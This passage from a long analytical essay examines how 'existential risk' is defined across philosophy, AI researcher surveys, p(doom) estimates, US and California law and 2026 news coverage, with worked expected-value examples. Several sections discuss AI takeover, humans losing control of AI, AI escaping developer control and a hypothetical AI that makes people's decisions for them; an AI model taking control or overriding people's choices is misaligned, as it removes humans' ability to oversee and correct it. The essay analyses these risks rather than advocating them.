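A better argument connects the two senses without relying on the shared word "existential". If meaningful, self-directed lives are a large part of what would make the future good, and AI permanently took them away from nearly everyone, humanity would have lost much of its potential in the ordinary technical sense. The philosopher Hans Jonas, a student of Heidegger, reached a similar position from the existentialist tradition. Schuster and Woods describe him as holding that people have a duty to preserve the capacity for responsibility itself, and that there should always be "a mankind worthy of the human name". A population that could no longer take responsibility for anything would fail this requirement, even if it survived in comfort for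 a very long time.

Suppose the future is worth 1,000 of the invented units used earlier, and 600 of them depend on people leading meaningful lives. A permanent and general loss of meaning leaves 400, a drop of 60%, which is an existential catastrophe at Greaves's 50% threshold but not at 90%. If there is a 30% chance that later generations get the full 1,000 back, the expected value is 580, a drop of 42%, which is below both thresholds. If the loss is permanent but the pleasures of Bostrom's utopia add 300 units, the drop is 30%. The argument that losing meaning would be an existential catastrophe can therefore fail because people might recover it or because other goods might compensate them.

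Vallor herself gives reasons to expect recovery. She cites the philosopher Albert Borgmann, who observed in 1984 that people often return to a practice just when a machine has almost replaced it. Home cooking revived after the microwave oven, and treadmills didn't stop people from running outdoors. Story's *Review of The AI Mirror* (2024) adds that confusion about a new technology tends to pass. Arthur Conan Doyle believed that faked photographs of fairies were real, but people have since learned what a photograph can prove.

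Deep redundancy, as in Bostrom's scenario, might last longer than confusion or neglect because it would continue for as long as the machines remained better at everything. It is therefore more likely to be permanent, although it is less clear that people would lose the meaning of their lives. Eisikovits and Vallor describe a more obvious loss, but people could reverse it more easily.

### What studies of AI users have found

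Krook cites a 2025 survey in which Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues, including researchers at Microsoft, asked 319 knowledge workers about their use of generative AI. They gave 936 examples of using it in their jobs and reported putting less mental effort into those tasks. Those with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking. The workers had shifted from producing answers toward checking facts, fitting the AI's output into a larger piece of work, and supervising the task.

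Krook takes this as evidence that skills such as recall and comprehension are wasting away. The survey doesn't establish that, because it measured reported effort, not ability, and people can put less effort into a task without becoming worse at it. The link with confidence could also run the other way, if people who dislike thinking hard about a task are more willing to trust AI with it. To find a loss of skill, researchers would have to test how well people work without AI, before and after a long period of using it, and compare them with people who had not used it.

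Krook reports that a study by OpenAI found emotional conversations with ChatGPT were rare. People who used it daily tended to have worse outcomes, and those who saw it as a friend were more likely to experience negative effects. Krook warns that these findings don't show causation, since isolated people may turn to ChatGPT more often. In another study, students described skills they felt they had lost, and one said "I cannot spell words anymore", blaming autocorrect. Such remarks suggest what researchers might test, but they don't measure how much skill anyone has lost.

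The economist Kunst examined wages and employment in more than 160 countries and found that technological change since the 1950s had greatly reduced the number of craft jobs in manufacturing. Workers then had fewer places to learn the skills. These longer records are better evidence of lasting change than any survey of chatbot users, because a skill can disappear from a workforce when no new workers learn it, even if nobody who has it forgets anything. But the data only cover jobs, and people can still practice a craft as a hobby after the factories close.

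None of these studies measured whether AI users find their lives less meaningful, and none tracked people who gave up AI to see whether their abilities returned. The shift in values that Rahman and colleagues found was brief, but nobody has used AI for long enough to show the effects of lifelong use.

### A contented population that decides nothing

Krook imagines an AI that is far more intelligent than people and acts in their interest. It picks their careers, partners and dinners, and tells them how to vote. People let it, because deciding for themselves only makes things worse, and eventually they lose the ability to decide. Krook considers this an existential risk because "no reward can adequately compensate" for losing autonomy.

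That can't be right as a general rule. Krook also reports an insurance study in which Waymo's driverless cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers. Plenty of people would give up driving for that much more safety. The claim is more plausible about a person's whole life than about the journey to work.

Krook's main comparison is with American slavery, whose defenders claimed that slaves were happy. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, explained that slaves sang most when they were most unhappy. His account shows that the defenders had the facts wrong, but it doesn't settle what to think of people who have no control over their lives and really are content.

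A closer comparison is a conservatorship, in which a court appoints someone to make another person's decisions. From 2008 to 2021, the singer Britney Spears's father controlled her money, work and daily schedule under an arrangement that was supposed to be for her own good. In 2021 she told a judge she wanted her life back, and the arrangement ended that year. If AI became the guardian of all humanity, people might have no judge they could ask to end the arrangement.

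Whether people can resume making their own decisions matters more than how many they have handed over to AI. Sartre argued that someone who asks for advice has already made a choice by choosing the adviser. By that reasoning, people who could stop consulting AI but prefer not to are still choosing, even if they make the same choice every day. They may be living badly by existentialist standards, but humanity has kept most of its potential.

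If people hand their decisions to AI and can never take them back, whether that is an existential catastrophe depends on what makes a life good. Someone who cares only about happiness may call this future a triumph, while someone who thinks self-direction is most of what matters will call it an existential catastrophe. Both have reason to worry about enfeeblement, because people who can't make decisions can't step in if the AI starts making bad ones.

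### One person's lasting despair

An illustrator who has spent thirty years learning to draw loses clients to AI that draws better and for almost nothing, and never again finds anything that seems worth doing. In the existentialist sense, this loss is complete. On Bostrom's grid, it is personal in scope and, if the despair never lifts, terminal in intensity. It is not an existential catastrophe, because it leaves humanity's future much as it was.

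Even if a hundred million people despaired after losing their work to AI, that might not be an existential catastrophe. Bostrom says in the Clearer Thinking interview that people's goals depend on their situation, which is partly why a very different world looks empty to us. Children who grow up after the last professional illustrator may build their lives around things we would find strange or pointless. That is no comfort to the illustrator, but it makes the despair less likely to continue through every later generation.

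An existentialist might reject the whole comparison because it is individual people, not humanity as a whole, who lose their sense of what to live for, and a life that has lost its meaning is no less empty because other people's lives are going well. The existentialist would be right that the loss happens to individuals, but a government choosing between retraining illustrators and preparing for a pandemic still needs to know how many people each danger would affect, and for how long.

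## What the term means in surveys, laws and news coverage

The research group AI Impacts, which first surveyed AI researchers in 2016, asks how likely AI is to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". This is the best-known survey question about AI, and it doesn't contain the words "existential risk".

That outcome is wider than extinction and narrower than existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense. It includes a future in which machines run everything and people can never regain control. It doesn't clearly include a permanent world dictatorship, because the dictator would be human, and it excludes a civilization that governs itself but stagnates forever. Respondents had to decide for themselves whether people who willingly handed power to AI systems that shared their values would be "disempowered".

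*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that 1,321 researchers in the 2023 round gave a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. They gave a single figure covering both extinction and disempowerment, so a researcher who answered 5% might have attributed nearly all of it to extinction, or almost none.

People who pass on these results tend to rename the outcome. *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives 14.4% as researchers' mean estimate of "extinction risk within 100 years", although the question included disempowerment. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models and chose the broader name for the result. (The models presumably learned from text that included the researchers' answers, so their 10% is hardly independent evidence.)

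*What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022) summarized the previous survey round and used "P(doom)", "x-risk" and "extinction" for the same outcome. The median for "x-risk" from humans failing to control AI was 10%, while the median for "extinction" from AI in general was 5%. Both questions had described the same outcome, so the higher number needed explaining, but a reader commented that it hadn't looked surprising at first because x-risk is a broader category than extinction.

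### A narrower question with a higher answer

Loss of control is one way AI could cause extinction or permanent disempowerment. Another is that terrorists might use an obedient AI to design a virus. Disaster through loss of control therefore can't be more likely than disaster through AI in general, yet on two occasions researchers' answers were higher for loss of control.

| Cause of extinction or permanent disempowerment | Year | Respondents | Median | Mean |
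|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 2022 | 149 | 5% | 15.7% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI | 2022 | 162 | 10% | 20.5% |
| Future AI advances | 2023 | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI | 2023 | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 2023 | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Each respondent saw only one of these questions, so no individual contradicted themselves. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) suggests two explanations. The groups may have differed by chance, or respondents may have used the representativeness heuristic, judging how likely something is by how well it fits a familiar picture. In the textbook example, people read about a politically active woman called Linda, and many think she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. The heuristic could apply here because an AI escaping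 human control is a familiar story, while "future AI advances" brings no particular story to mind.

Chance was a reasonable explanation for the pattern in 2022, when each group had about 150 people, but a weaker one after the pattern returned in much larger groups in 2023. The 2023 means differed by 3.2 points, or about 2.7 standard errors based on the published standard deviations. Chance alone would produce a gap that large in fewer than one in a hundred surveys.

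The medians exaggerate the gap. Respondents tend to give round numbers, and Grace noticed that the middle respondent is close to the divide between those who answer 5% and those who answer 10%. Across the three questions in 2023, the share who answered 10% or more varied only from about 41% to 51%, but that was enough to double the median.

Some respondents may also have misread the question about control. It asked about the chance of "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" leading to extinction, which they could have read as the chance of extinction if people were unable to control AI. A higher answer to that question would be consistent. This is a guess, but AI Impacts could test it by asking how likely it is that people will lose control of AI and go extinct as a result.

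Wording can have much larger effects on people without a technical background. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* cites an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of almost a million depending on how researchers asked. People gave much lower estimates after seeing example odds of other unlikely events.

The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich declined to take the AI Impacts survey after reading the questions, because he thought many of them took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Only 15% of the researchers invited took part, so if others declined for the same reason, the results would overstate how worried the field is.

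Another survey question gives some support to this worry. Respondents had to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes of human-level AI, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The worst category seems at least as broad as extinction or disempowerment, but respondents gave it a mean of only 9%, compared with 14% to 19% on the questions that asked about disaster alone. The median was still 5%, so being asked directly about extinction does not seem to be the only reason respondents expressed concern.

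### Thresholds for extinction and catastrophe

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, used numerical thresholds instead of descriptions. Its organizers defined extinction as a human population below 5,000, and catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Humanity would therefore count as extinct if only 4,000 people survived, even if their descendants repopulated the Earth. Neither definition covered existential catastrophes that kill few people or none, such as a permanent world dictatorship established without deaths.

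*Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives median forecasts of catastrophe and extinction from any cause by 2100. Experts put catastrophe at 20% and extinction at 6%. "Superforecasters", people with a good record on short-range predictions, put them at 9% and 1%. For AI alone, the experts' medians were 12% and 3%, and the superforecasters' were about 2% and 0.4%. Both groups gave AI catastrophe at least four times the probability of AI extinction, so estimates of AI risk depend heavily on which outcome the question is about.

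*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a more recent survey, used a far lower threshold, giving more than a million deaths or losses above $100 billion as its example of catastrophic harm. The survey asked 272 experts to judge 24 kinds of AI risk. For 18 of them, the experts gave at least a 10% chance of such harm within five years if current trends continued. The estimate for inequality and unemployment stayed above 10% even with practical countermeasures. Hurricane Katrina cost more than $100 billion, so a rich country has already lived through a catastrophe of this financial size. The percentages can't be added up, since one disaster could belong to several kinds.

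*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) kept the AI Impacts wording but added an instruction to assume that AI companies proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention". The 89 respondents, from an audience at Harvard, gave a median estimate of 50% before a talk by Soares and 70% after it. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people chose to attend the event and that the added assumption may have raised the estimates. For example, someone who sees an even chance that governments will intervene, and puts the risk at 4% if they do and 40% if they don't, should answer 22% to the AI Impacts question and 40% to the Harvard one.

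### What p(doom) leaves out

P(doom), a person's stated probability that AI leads to disaster, usually comes with even less detail. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists figures up to 99.9% and warns that many of the people who state them give no time frame, mean different things by "doom" and make different assumptions about how AI will develop.

Published figures for Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of AI risk differ widely and may not refer to the same outcome. *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives 10% to 20%, while *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) gives 50%, taken from a Wikipedia list. The latter paper describes the list as estimates of human extinction, but its footnote quotes Wikipedia's definition of p(doom), which refers to "existentially catastrophic outcomes". *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) quotes Hinton giving a 10% chance that AI will "wipe out humanity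 in the next 20 years", and on another occasion more than 50% for "the existential threat". He may have meant extinction both times but over different periods, or the second phrase may have covered more than extinction; the quotations don't make clear which.

Other well-known estimates refer to something vaguer than extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes the original wording of Yoshua Bengio's and Dario Amodei's estimates, and neither mentions everyone dying.

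Paul Christiano gives unusually precise time frames for his risk estimates. On September 9, in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he estimated the risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" at 4% over one year and 15% over three. He said the numbers expressed his subjective beliefs and were not the output of a model. In November, he said the risk of an AI takeover over the next year looked more like 10% than 1%, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. He had changed his mind partly because AI systems had produced hundreds of new mathematical results in about a month. Most of the increase is probably real, since the two terms are close in meaning, but a takeover that people later reversed would count only as a "takeover", not as an "irreversible loss of control".

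| Person | Figure | Outcome in the person's own words | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio, 2023 | 20% | AI "turns out catastrophic" | Not stated |
| Amodei | 10–25% | "catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" | Not stated |
| Hinton | 10% | AI will "wipe out humanity" | 20 years |
| Hinton, 2024 | More than 50% | "the existential threat" | Not stated |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | More than 10% | AI could "kill all humans" | 10 years |
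| Christiano, September 2026 | 4% | "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" | 1 year |
| Christiano, September 2026 | 15% | The same | 3 years |

Averaging such figures is misleading because they cover different outcomes. Three people might each think there is a 3% chance that AI kills everyone, a further 7% chance that people survive but permanently lose power to AI, and a further 5% chance of some other existential catastrophe, such as a permanent dictatorship. If one reports extinction risk, another answers the AI Impacts question, and the third reports existential risk, their figures will be 3%, 10% and 15%. They will seem to disagree by a factor of five although they agree completely, and their average of about 9% will not be the probability of any outcome they had in mind.

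### Definitions in American law

Congress chose the narrow meaning in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, now part of Title 6 of the U.S. Code. The Act defines existential risk as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction". A permanent world dictatorship is therefore not an existential risk under the Act, but it would presumably be a global catastrophic risk, which the Act defines as the risk of events that could "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale".

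The Act then combines the two terms and loses the distinction between them. It defines "global catastrophic and existential threats" as those that may cause "systemic failure or destruction of critical infrastructure or significant harm to human civilization". A long nationwide blackout might qualify, even if everybody survived and other countries were unaffected. The Senate version on govinfo had been stricter, requiring significant harm to civilization "at the global scale" or human extinction. Readers who see only the phrase "existential threats" in the enacted version could easily overestimate what it requires.

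So far the definitions have mostly guided research. The Act required the Department of Homeland Security to assess these risks and report to Congress every ten years. Pielke's article *Global Existential Risks* describes the first assessment and quotes the separate definitions of the two terms, but its title combines them again.

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, imposes duties on AI companies without relying on the word "existential". AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's most advanced models will contribute, in a single incident, to death or serious injury for more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without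 meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control.

The threshold for a catastrophe fell while legislators were working on the bill, from more than 100 people in an earlier California Assembly analysis to more than 50 in a later one. The cutoff of 50 is arbitrary, but regulators can check whether an event exceeds it.

The duties in SB 53 suggest why legislators prefer such terms. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and can face civil penalties. A court could decide whether an incident injured 51 people, but would struggle to decide whether an AI system had endangered most of humanity's potential. The law's findings also call for "standardized, and objective reporting", which would be difficult if each company defined the outcome according to its own values. A low threshold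 also makes it possible to enforce the law, which could not happen if it applied only after human extinction.

| Where the definition comes from | Deaths needed for a "catastrophe" | Financial alternative |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | More than 50, including serious injuries | More than $1 billion |
| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* | More than 1 million | More than $100 billion |
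| Bostrom and Cirkovic | Roughly 10 million | Roughly $10 trillion |
| The forecasting tournament | More than 10% of humanity, or about 800 million | None |

The highest number of deaths in the table is about 16 million times the lowest, so "a 10% risk of catastrophe from AI" means very little unless the speaker says how many deaths count as a catastrophe.

Definitions built on countable terms also exclude some risks. SB 53 covers single incidents, so it would not cover the accumulation of small harms that Kasirzadeh describes or the slow loss of human influence known as gradual disempowerment. It also excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government". The definition would therefore not cover a president who used AI to entrench himself by legal means, even though the result could be far worse than an incident that injured 51 people.

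### From the 2023 statement to the warnings of autumn 2026

In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that did not use the word "existential". It called for making the reduction of "the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority, alongside other "societal-scale risks" like nuclear war and pandemics. Hinton, Bengio and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed it. Kestin and Soares report that 70% of American voters polled that July agreed with the statement, as did about 40% of Harvard undergraduates surveyed in 2024.

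The sentence compares extinction with disasters that would probably not cause it. In *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the evidence, ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) considers it very unlikely that a natural pandemic would be the primary cause of human extinction, and unlikely that a nuclear war would cause it directly. The term "societal-scale" is broad enough to cover AI, pandemics and nuclear war. Kestin and Soares drop this careful wording when they describe the polls as showing agreement that AI deserves attention "alongside other existential risks".

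Extinction returned to the news on September 8, 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warns the AI race could end in human extinction* (2026), Coxon wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger agreed in a reply that AI "could kill all humans" and put the chance at more than 10%. Both were referring to human extinction, the narrowest meaning of "existential risk", and Tom's Hardware repeated it accurately in its headline, *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*.

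Samuel Marks, who leads research at Anthropic on supervising AI systems that may become smarter than people, widened the claim in a post supporting Coxon. He wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", and ended by hoping to make "these extinction-level bad outcomes" less likely. *Are We Cooked?* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces the post.

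Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, found the phrase grimly funny and asked which outcomes are similarly bad. Greaves's expected-value test would include a permanent tyranny or a world of torment, and Marks may have meant something like that, but didn't name any such outcomes. "Similarly bad" is vaguer than the AI Impacts wording, which at least requires the outcome to be permanent and to involve a loss of power.

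Benthall also argues that a warning about AI dominating humanity concerns a different "exposure", or thing at risk, from a warning about AI killing everyone. The first is about human self-rule and the second is about human lives. In the terms used for the 2002 definition, humanity is at risk in both cases and only the outcome differs. Benthall's practical point holds either way, because someone who wants to prevent domination needs to study how people have resisted it in the past, which virologists have little expertise in.

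The day after Coxon resigned, Christiano published the statement about loss of control. He expected people to permanently lose control of a superintelligence built without better alignment, and said "most people could die" if they did. He gave no probability for everyone dying. Chivers (2026) covered his statement under the headline *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, which presents a warning about control as one about extinction. The change matters because, as Sienicki and Sienicki stress, claims about extinction and claims about permanent disempowerment need different evidence.

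Critics also addressed the narrowest version. Coxon told a television presenter that humans might not be here in five years. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Gary Marcus (2026) replied that nobody needed to worry about that scenario. His reply is fair to what Coxon said, but even if it is right, it doesn't show that Christiano is wrong about losing control.

The mathematician Timothy Gowers was more explicit about terms than anyone else in the exchange. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) states that "x-risk" means only the risk of extinction from AI, and that "the probability of x-risk" means the probability of extinction by AI. By Sartori's standard this is a sound way to change a term, because readers could not mistake what it means. Gowers then calculates that reducing the probability by 0.1% would save more than eight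 million lives in expectation. That figure counts only people alive now, not the later generations that Bostrom's definition includes, so Gowers has narrowed both the outcome and the measure of how bad it is.

### Is public use narrowing?

Some evidence suggests that "existential risk" increasingly means extinction, but it doesn't establish a trend. Congress wrote that meaning into law, Gowers adopted it for a wide readership, and Swoboda and colleagues recommend it to researchers. ÓhÉigeartaigh quotes Bostrom's broad definition, then says the review may use "existential risk" and "extinction risk" interchangeably because it is about what could kill everyone. But Word Spy's first citation for the narrow meaning of "x-risk" dates from 2007, and in 2023 Harris used "existential" in a much broader sense.

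The people who gave the warnings rarely used the term. It doesn't appear in the 2023 statement, Christiano's statement or Marks's post. Nor does it appear in the open letter that Marks mentions, signed by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, which warns that AI may advance "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". People now often use plainer phrases, such as "kill all humans" and "loss of control", where they once used "existential risk". If that continues, the term could come to mean extinction in public simply because people who fear something else have stopped using it.

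Showing whether the term's meaning is changing would take more than a few quotations from one news story or a count of publications. Bibliometric studies, such as the 2024 analysis of research on global catastrophic risk by Jehn and colleagues that ÓhÉigeartaigh cites, are good at tracking how a field grows. To track meaning, researchers would need to draw a random sample of passages containing "existential risk", "existential threat" or "x-risk" from the same journals, newspapers and forums for every year since 2002. At least two people would then read each passage independently and record what was at risk, what would happen to it, and whether the writer thought the loss would be permanent. The researchers would also have to count phrases such as "loss of control" to see whether those were replacing the older term.

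The researchers would have to report each kind of source separately, because the mix of writers has changed, and that alone could narrow the typical meaning in print. Suppose that specialists use the broad meaning 80% of the time and journalists 10% of the time. If specialists write 90% of the passages in an early year, 73% of all passages will have the broad meaning. If journalists write 90% of them in a later year, the figure will be 17%, even though neither group has changed how it uses the term.

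## How the choice of definition changes analysis and priorities

Inconsistent definitions of "existential risk" do the most harm when people use the term to decide what to work on. Bostrom ranked existential risk above other problems because the outcomes he had in mind would be nearly total and permanent losses. A writer who extends the term to other outcomes can't assume that Bostrom's argument still applies.

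### Why existential risk came first

Bostrom's argument multiplies a small change in probability by an enormous loss. In 2013 he supposed, as a cautious estimate, that the Earth could support a billion people for another billion years, which would allow 10¹⁶ lives of normal length. Extinction would prevent all of them. Reducing its probability by a millionth of a percentage point, or one in 100 million, would therefore save 100 million lives in expectation.

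*Beyond Existential Risk* (MacAskill and Assadi, 2026) quotes Bostrom's earlier conclusion that for a utilitarian who cares only about expected total well-being, minimizing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four". Under the maxipok rule, anyone acting for the impartial good should similarly maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", which Bostrom defines as any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe.

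The size of the loss matters because a disaster that destroys 0.01% of the future's value has to be 10,000 times as likely as extinction to be equally important. Permanence matters because even a terrible century is only one ten-millionth of a billion years. The outcomes that a broader definition adds deserve the same priority as extinction only if the losses they cause are also nearly total and permanent.

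The argument also assumes that humanity will be fairly safe later on. Ben Millwood points this out in a comment on Hutchinson's *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* (2026), an essay about people who give great weight to the far future. If the risk of extinction is 20% in every century, humanity will survive four more centuries on average, and removing this century's risk adds only one. If the danger ends after this century and the future could last 10,000 centuries, removing the same 20% risk adds an average of 2,000 centuries.

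The mathematician Olle Häggström finds Bostrom's reasoning hard to fault in the abstract but dreads politicians taking it literally. *Is Existential Risk a Useless Category?*, an online discussion of a critique by Torres, quotes a passage in which he imagines a US president who hears that a lunatic somewhere in Germany has a one-in-a-million chance of wiping out humanity. With 10¹⁶ lives at stake, the expected loss is ten billion lives, so a president who did only this arithmetic might destroy the whole country. Häggström notes that the attack could easily raise the risk of nuclear war by more than one in a million, but he ultimately argues that some acts are forbidden no matter how much future value is at stake. Widening the definition of existential risk makes this danger worse, since a government could then apply the same arithmetic to many more threats.

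### A worked example

The numbers below are invented, and at most one of the three outcomes happens. The democratic decline is one that people later reverse.

| Outcome | Probability | Share of the future's value lost | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 2% | 100% | 2% |
| Permanent world dictatorship | 3% | 60% | 1.8% |
| Recoverable democratic decline | 30% | 0.01% | 0.003% |

The headline risk depends on which rows a writer calls existential.

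| What counts as existential | Headline risk | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction only | 2% | 2% |
| Extinction and dictatorship | 5% | 3.8% |
| All three | 35% | 3.803% |

Including the dictatorship nearly doubles the expected loss, so leaving it out would be a serious omission. Adding the decline raises the headline risk sevenfold, to 35%, but increases the expected loss by less than a thousandth. A reader who took 35% for the chance of losing everything would overestimate the expected loss by a factor of about nine. Preventing the decline altogether would reduce the expected loss by as much as lowering the risk of extinction from 2% to 1.997%.

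The figure of 0.01% is high for the third case. In a future of a billion years, it represents 100,000 years' worth of value, whereas a recoverable decline might last a few decades. Such a decline can still be terrible for the people who live through it. A commenter on Torres's critique observes that a loss may be negligible compared with a far larger one without being negligible in absolute terms.

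Whether the dictatorship counts as an existential catastrophe depends on the threshold. Its 60% loss qualifies at Greaves's 50% threshold but not at the 90% threshold. Under the higher threshold, a strict follower of maxipok would ignore the dictatorship even though it accounts for almost half of the total expected loss. Multiplying each probability by its loss avoids this problem because the result doesn't depend on how the outcome is classified.

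### When democratic decline does matter

Suppose now that some of the declines never end, and harden into a world dictatorship that costs 60% of the future's value. The 3% in the first table covers only dictatorships that arise in other ways. If q is the share of declines that become permanent, the expected loss from decline is

30% × [q × 60% + (1 − q) × 0.01%].

| Share of declines that become permanent | Expected loss from decline | Existential risk at the 50% threshold |
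|---|---|---|
| None | 0.003% | 5% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.183% | 5.3% |
| 1 in 20 | 0.903% | 6.5% |
| 1 in 10 | 1.803% | 8% |

At one in ten, democratic decline matters as much as all dictatorships that arise in other ways, and at about one in nine it matters as much as extinction. Even if only one decline in 6,000 never ended, permanent cases would account for half of the expected loss from decline.

Anyone who counts democratic decline among the gravest risks from AI should therefore offer evidence about how likely it is to become permanent. Showing that it is common is not enough, because if every country recovered, doubling the 30% to 60% would only raise the expected loss from 0.003% to 0.006%.

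Priorities depend on how much it costs to reduce each danger, as well as on its expected loss. If one decline in 100 became permanent, lowering the chance of decline from 30% to 20% would save about 0.06% of the future's value. Lowering the risk of extinction by 0.06 percentage points would save as much, but it might cost more. A list of existential risks therefore needs estimates of each risk's size and the cost of reducing it before anyone can use it to decide which to work on.

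### What a wide meaning gains and loses

MacAskill and Assadi describe the idea of existential risk as having widened gradually. Fear of nuclear winter in the late twentieth century drew attention to human extinction in general, and Bostrom then drew attention to other ways humanity could lose its future. Without that second step, researchers studying existential risk could have considered a permanent dictatorship outside their field.

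A broad definition also encourages people to study the causes that different risks share. Hutchinson points out that a pause in AI development would give the world time to prepare for both extinction and totalitarianism, and that protecting whistleblowers at AI companies could expose both dangers. One danger can also make the other more likely. A commenter suggests that a dictator might give AI systems more power to stay in office, which would make it easier for those systems to take over.

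*Beyond Simple Existential Risk*, the text of a talk to effective altruists, argues that they unfairly neglect a "complex" approach to existential risk and that the simple approach can never give a complete account. But taking a broader view of causes doesn't require counting more outcomes as existential. A researcher could study how polarization, fragile supply chains and careless AI companies might combine to kill everyone, while still using "existential risk" to mean only extinction.

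Grouping outcomes together can also hide differences in how to prevent them. Defenses against engineered viruses might save humanity from extinction but would do little to stop a dictator. Hutchinson adds that someone focused on extinction has more reason to work on misaligned AI than on people misusing AI, because human rulers usually have some use for other humans.

The most visible problem with a broad definition of "existential risk" is that nobody can safely compare surveys and forecasts. A broad definition also makes some claims almost impossible to refute. If a forecaster predicts that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2035, and counts damaged public trust as one, it is hard to imagine what would prove the forecast wrong. A forecast of human extinction by 2035 would be proved wrong if anyone were still alive in 2036.

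Recommendations can become empty in the same way. Charlie Guthmann, another commenter on Hutchinson's essay, thinks it is very uncertain whether reducing extinction risk is good on balance, but calls reducing existential risk "almost tautologically positive to the point of uselessness". If an existential catastrophe is defined as whatever ruins the future, everyone can agree to prevent it without agreeing on any action.

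A broad definition also makes it easier to defend a weak claim by switching to a better-supported one, which philosophers call a motte-and-bailey argument. For example, someone might say that AI is already an existential threat because of its effect on elections. When a critic replies that elections can recover, the speaker asks whether the critic denies that AI could kill everyone. The critic may well accept that it could, but the original claim was about elections.

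*Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions* (Arepo, 2022) argues that even established terms such as "global catastrophe" are ambiguous and biased. It proposes a new hierarchy of terms to encourage people to think in expected values, particularly about catastrophes that fall short of extinction. Arepo later commented under Hutchinson's essay that nobody can calculate the long-run harm of such catastrophes precisely, but that this is no reason to treat it as negligible.

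In the worked example, extending the definition from extinction to include permanent dictatorship is worthwhile on balance, because it adds a large expected loss that the narrower definition leaves out. Extending it again to include recoverable decline adds almost nothing to the expected loss and makes the headline figure much harder to interpret.

### The challenge to maxipok

MacAskill and the research group Forethought think even Bostrom's broad meaning leaves out much of what matters. In *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, MacAskill (2025) models the expected value of the future as the chance of survival multiplied by the value of the future if humanity survives. Here "not surviving" includes any near-term event that locks in a future of almost no value, whether or not people die.

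Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, and its future if it survives is worth 10% of the best feasible one. The expected value is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. Making survival certain would raise this to 0.1, a gain of 0.02. Making the future after survival as good as possible would instead raise it to 0.8, a gain of 0.72, which is 36 times as much.

The result depends heavily on the inputs, and MacAskill says the argument fails for people with a very high p(doom). With a 20% chance of survival and a future worth 50% of the best, guaranteeing survival would add 0.4, while making the future perfect would add only 0.1. The model also compares the sizes of the two problems but not how much anyone can do about them. MacAskill admits that the argument may fail on this point, but replies that work on AI safety looked hopeless a decade ago too. He also expects people who aren't altruists to do more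 for survival than for the quality of the future, since most people badly want to stay alive and few worry about subtle moral mistakes thousands of years from now.

MacAskill and Assadi make the challenge more exact. Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K the expected value of the future if humanity avoids one, with a catastrophe worth 0. If some action changes these from P₀ and K₀ to P₁ and K₁, its total effect is

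(P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀).

The part before the plus sign is the action's "existential impact", which comes from making catastrophe less likely. The rest is its "trajectory impact", which comes from making a future without catastrophe better or worse.

In their main example, small terrorist groups could use advanced bioweapons to kill everyone, and governments consider forming a strong world government in response. This government would cut the risk of extinction from 1% to 0%, but its authoritarian control would permanently make the future 5% less valuable. If a future without catastrophe would otherwise be worth 1,000, the existential impact is 0.01 × 1,000 = 10, and the trajectory impact is 1 × (950 − 1,000) = −50. The world government therefore lowers expected value by 40, but it is still the better choice under maxipok because it makes an OK outcome certain.

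### Are possible futures either very good or nearly worthless?

Bostrom wrote that the concept of existential risk is most useful if likely futures fall fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones. MacAskill and Assadi call a strong version of this assumption "Dichotomy" and consider three arguments for it. If Dichotomy is true, improving an already good future can add very little, so people should concentrate on avoiding catastrophe.

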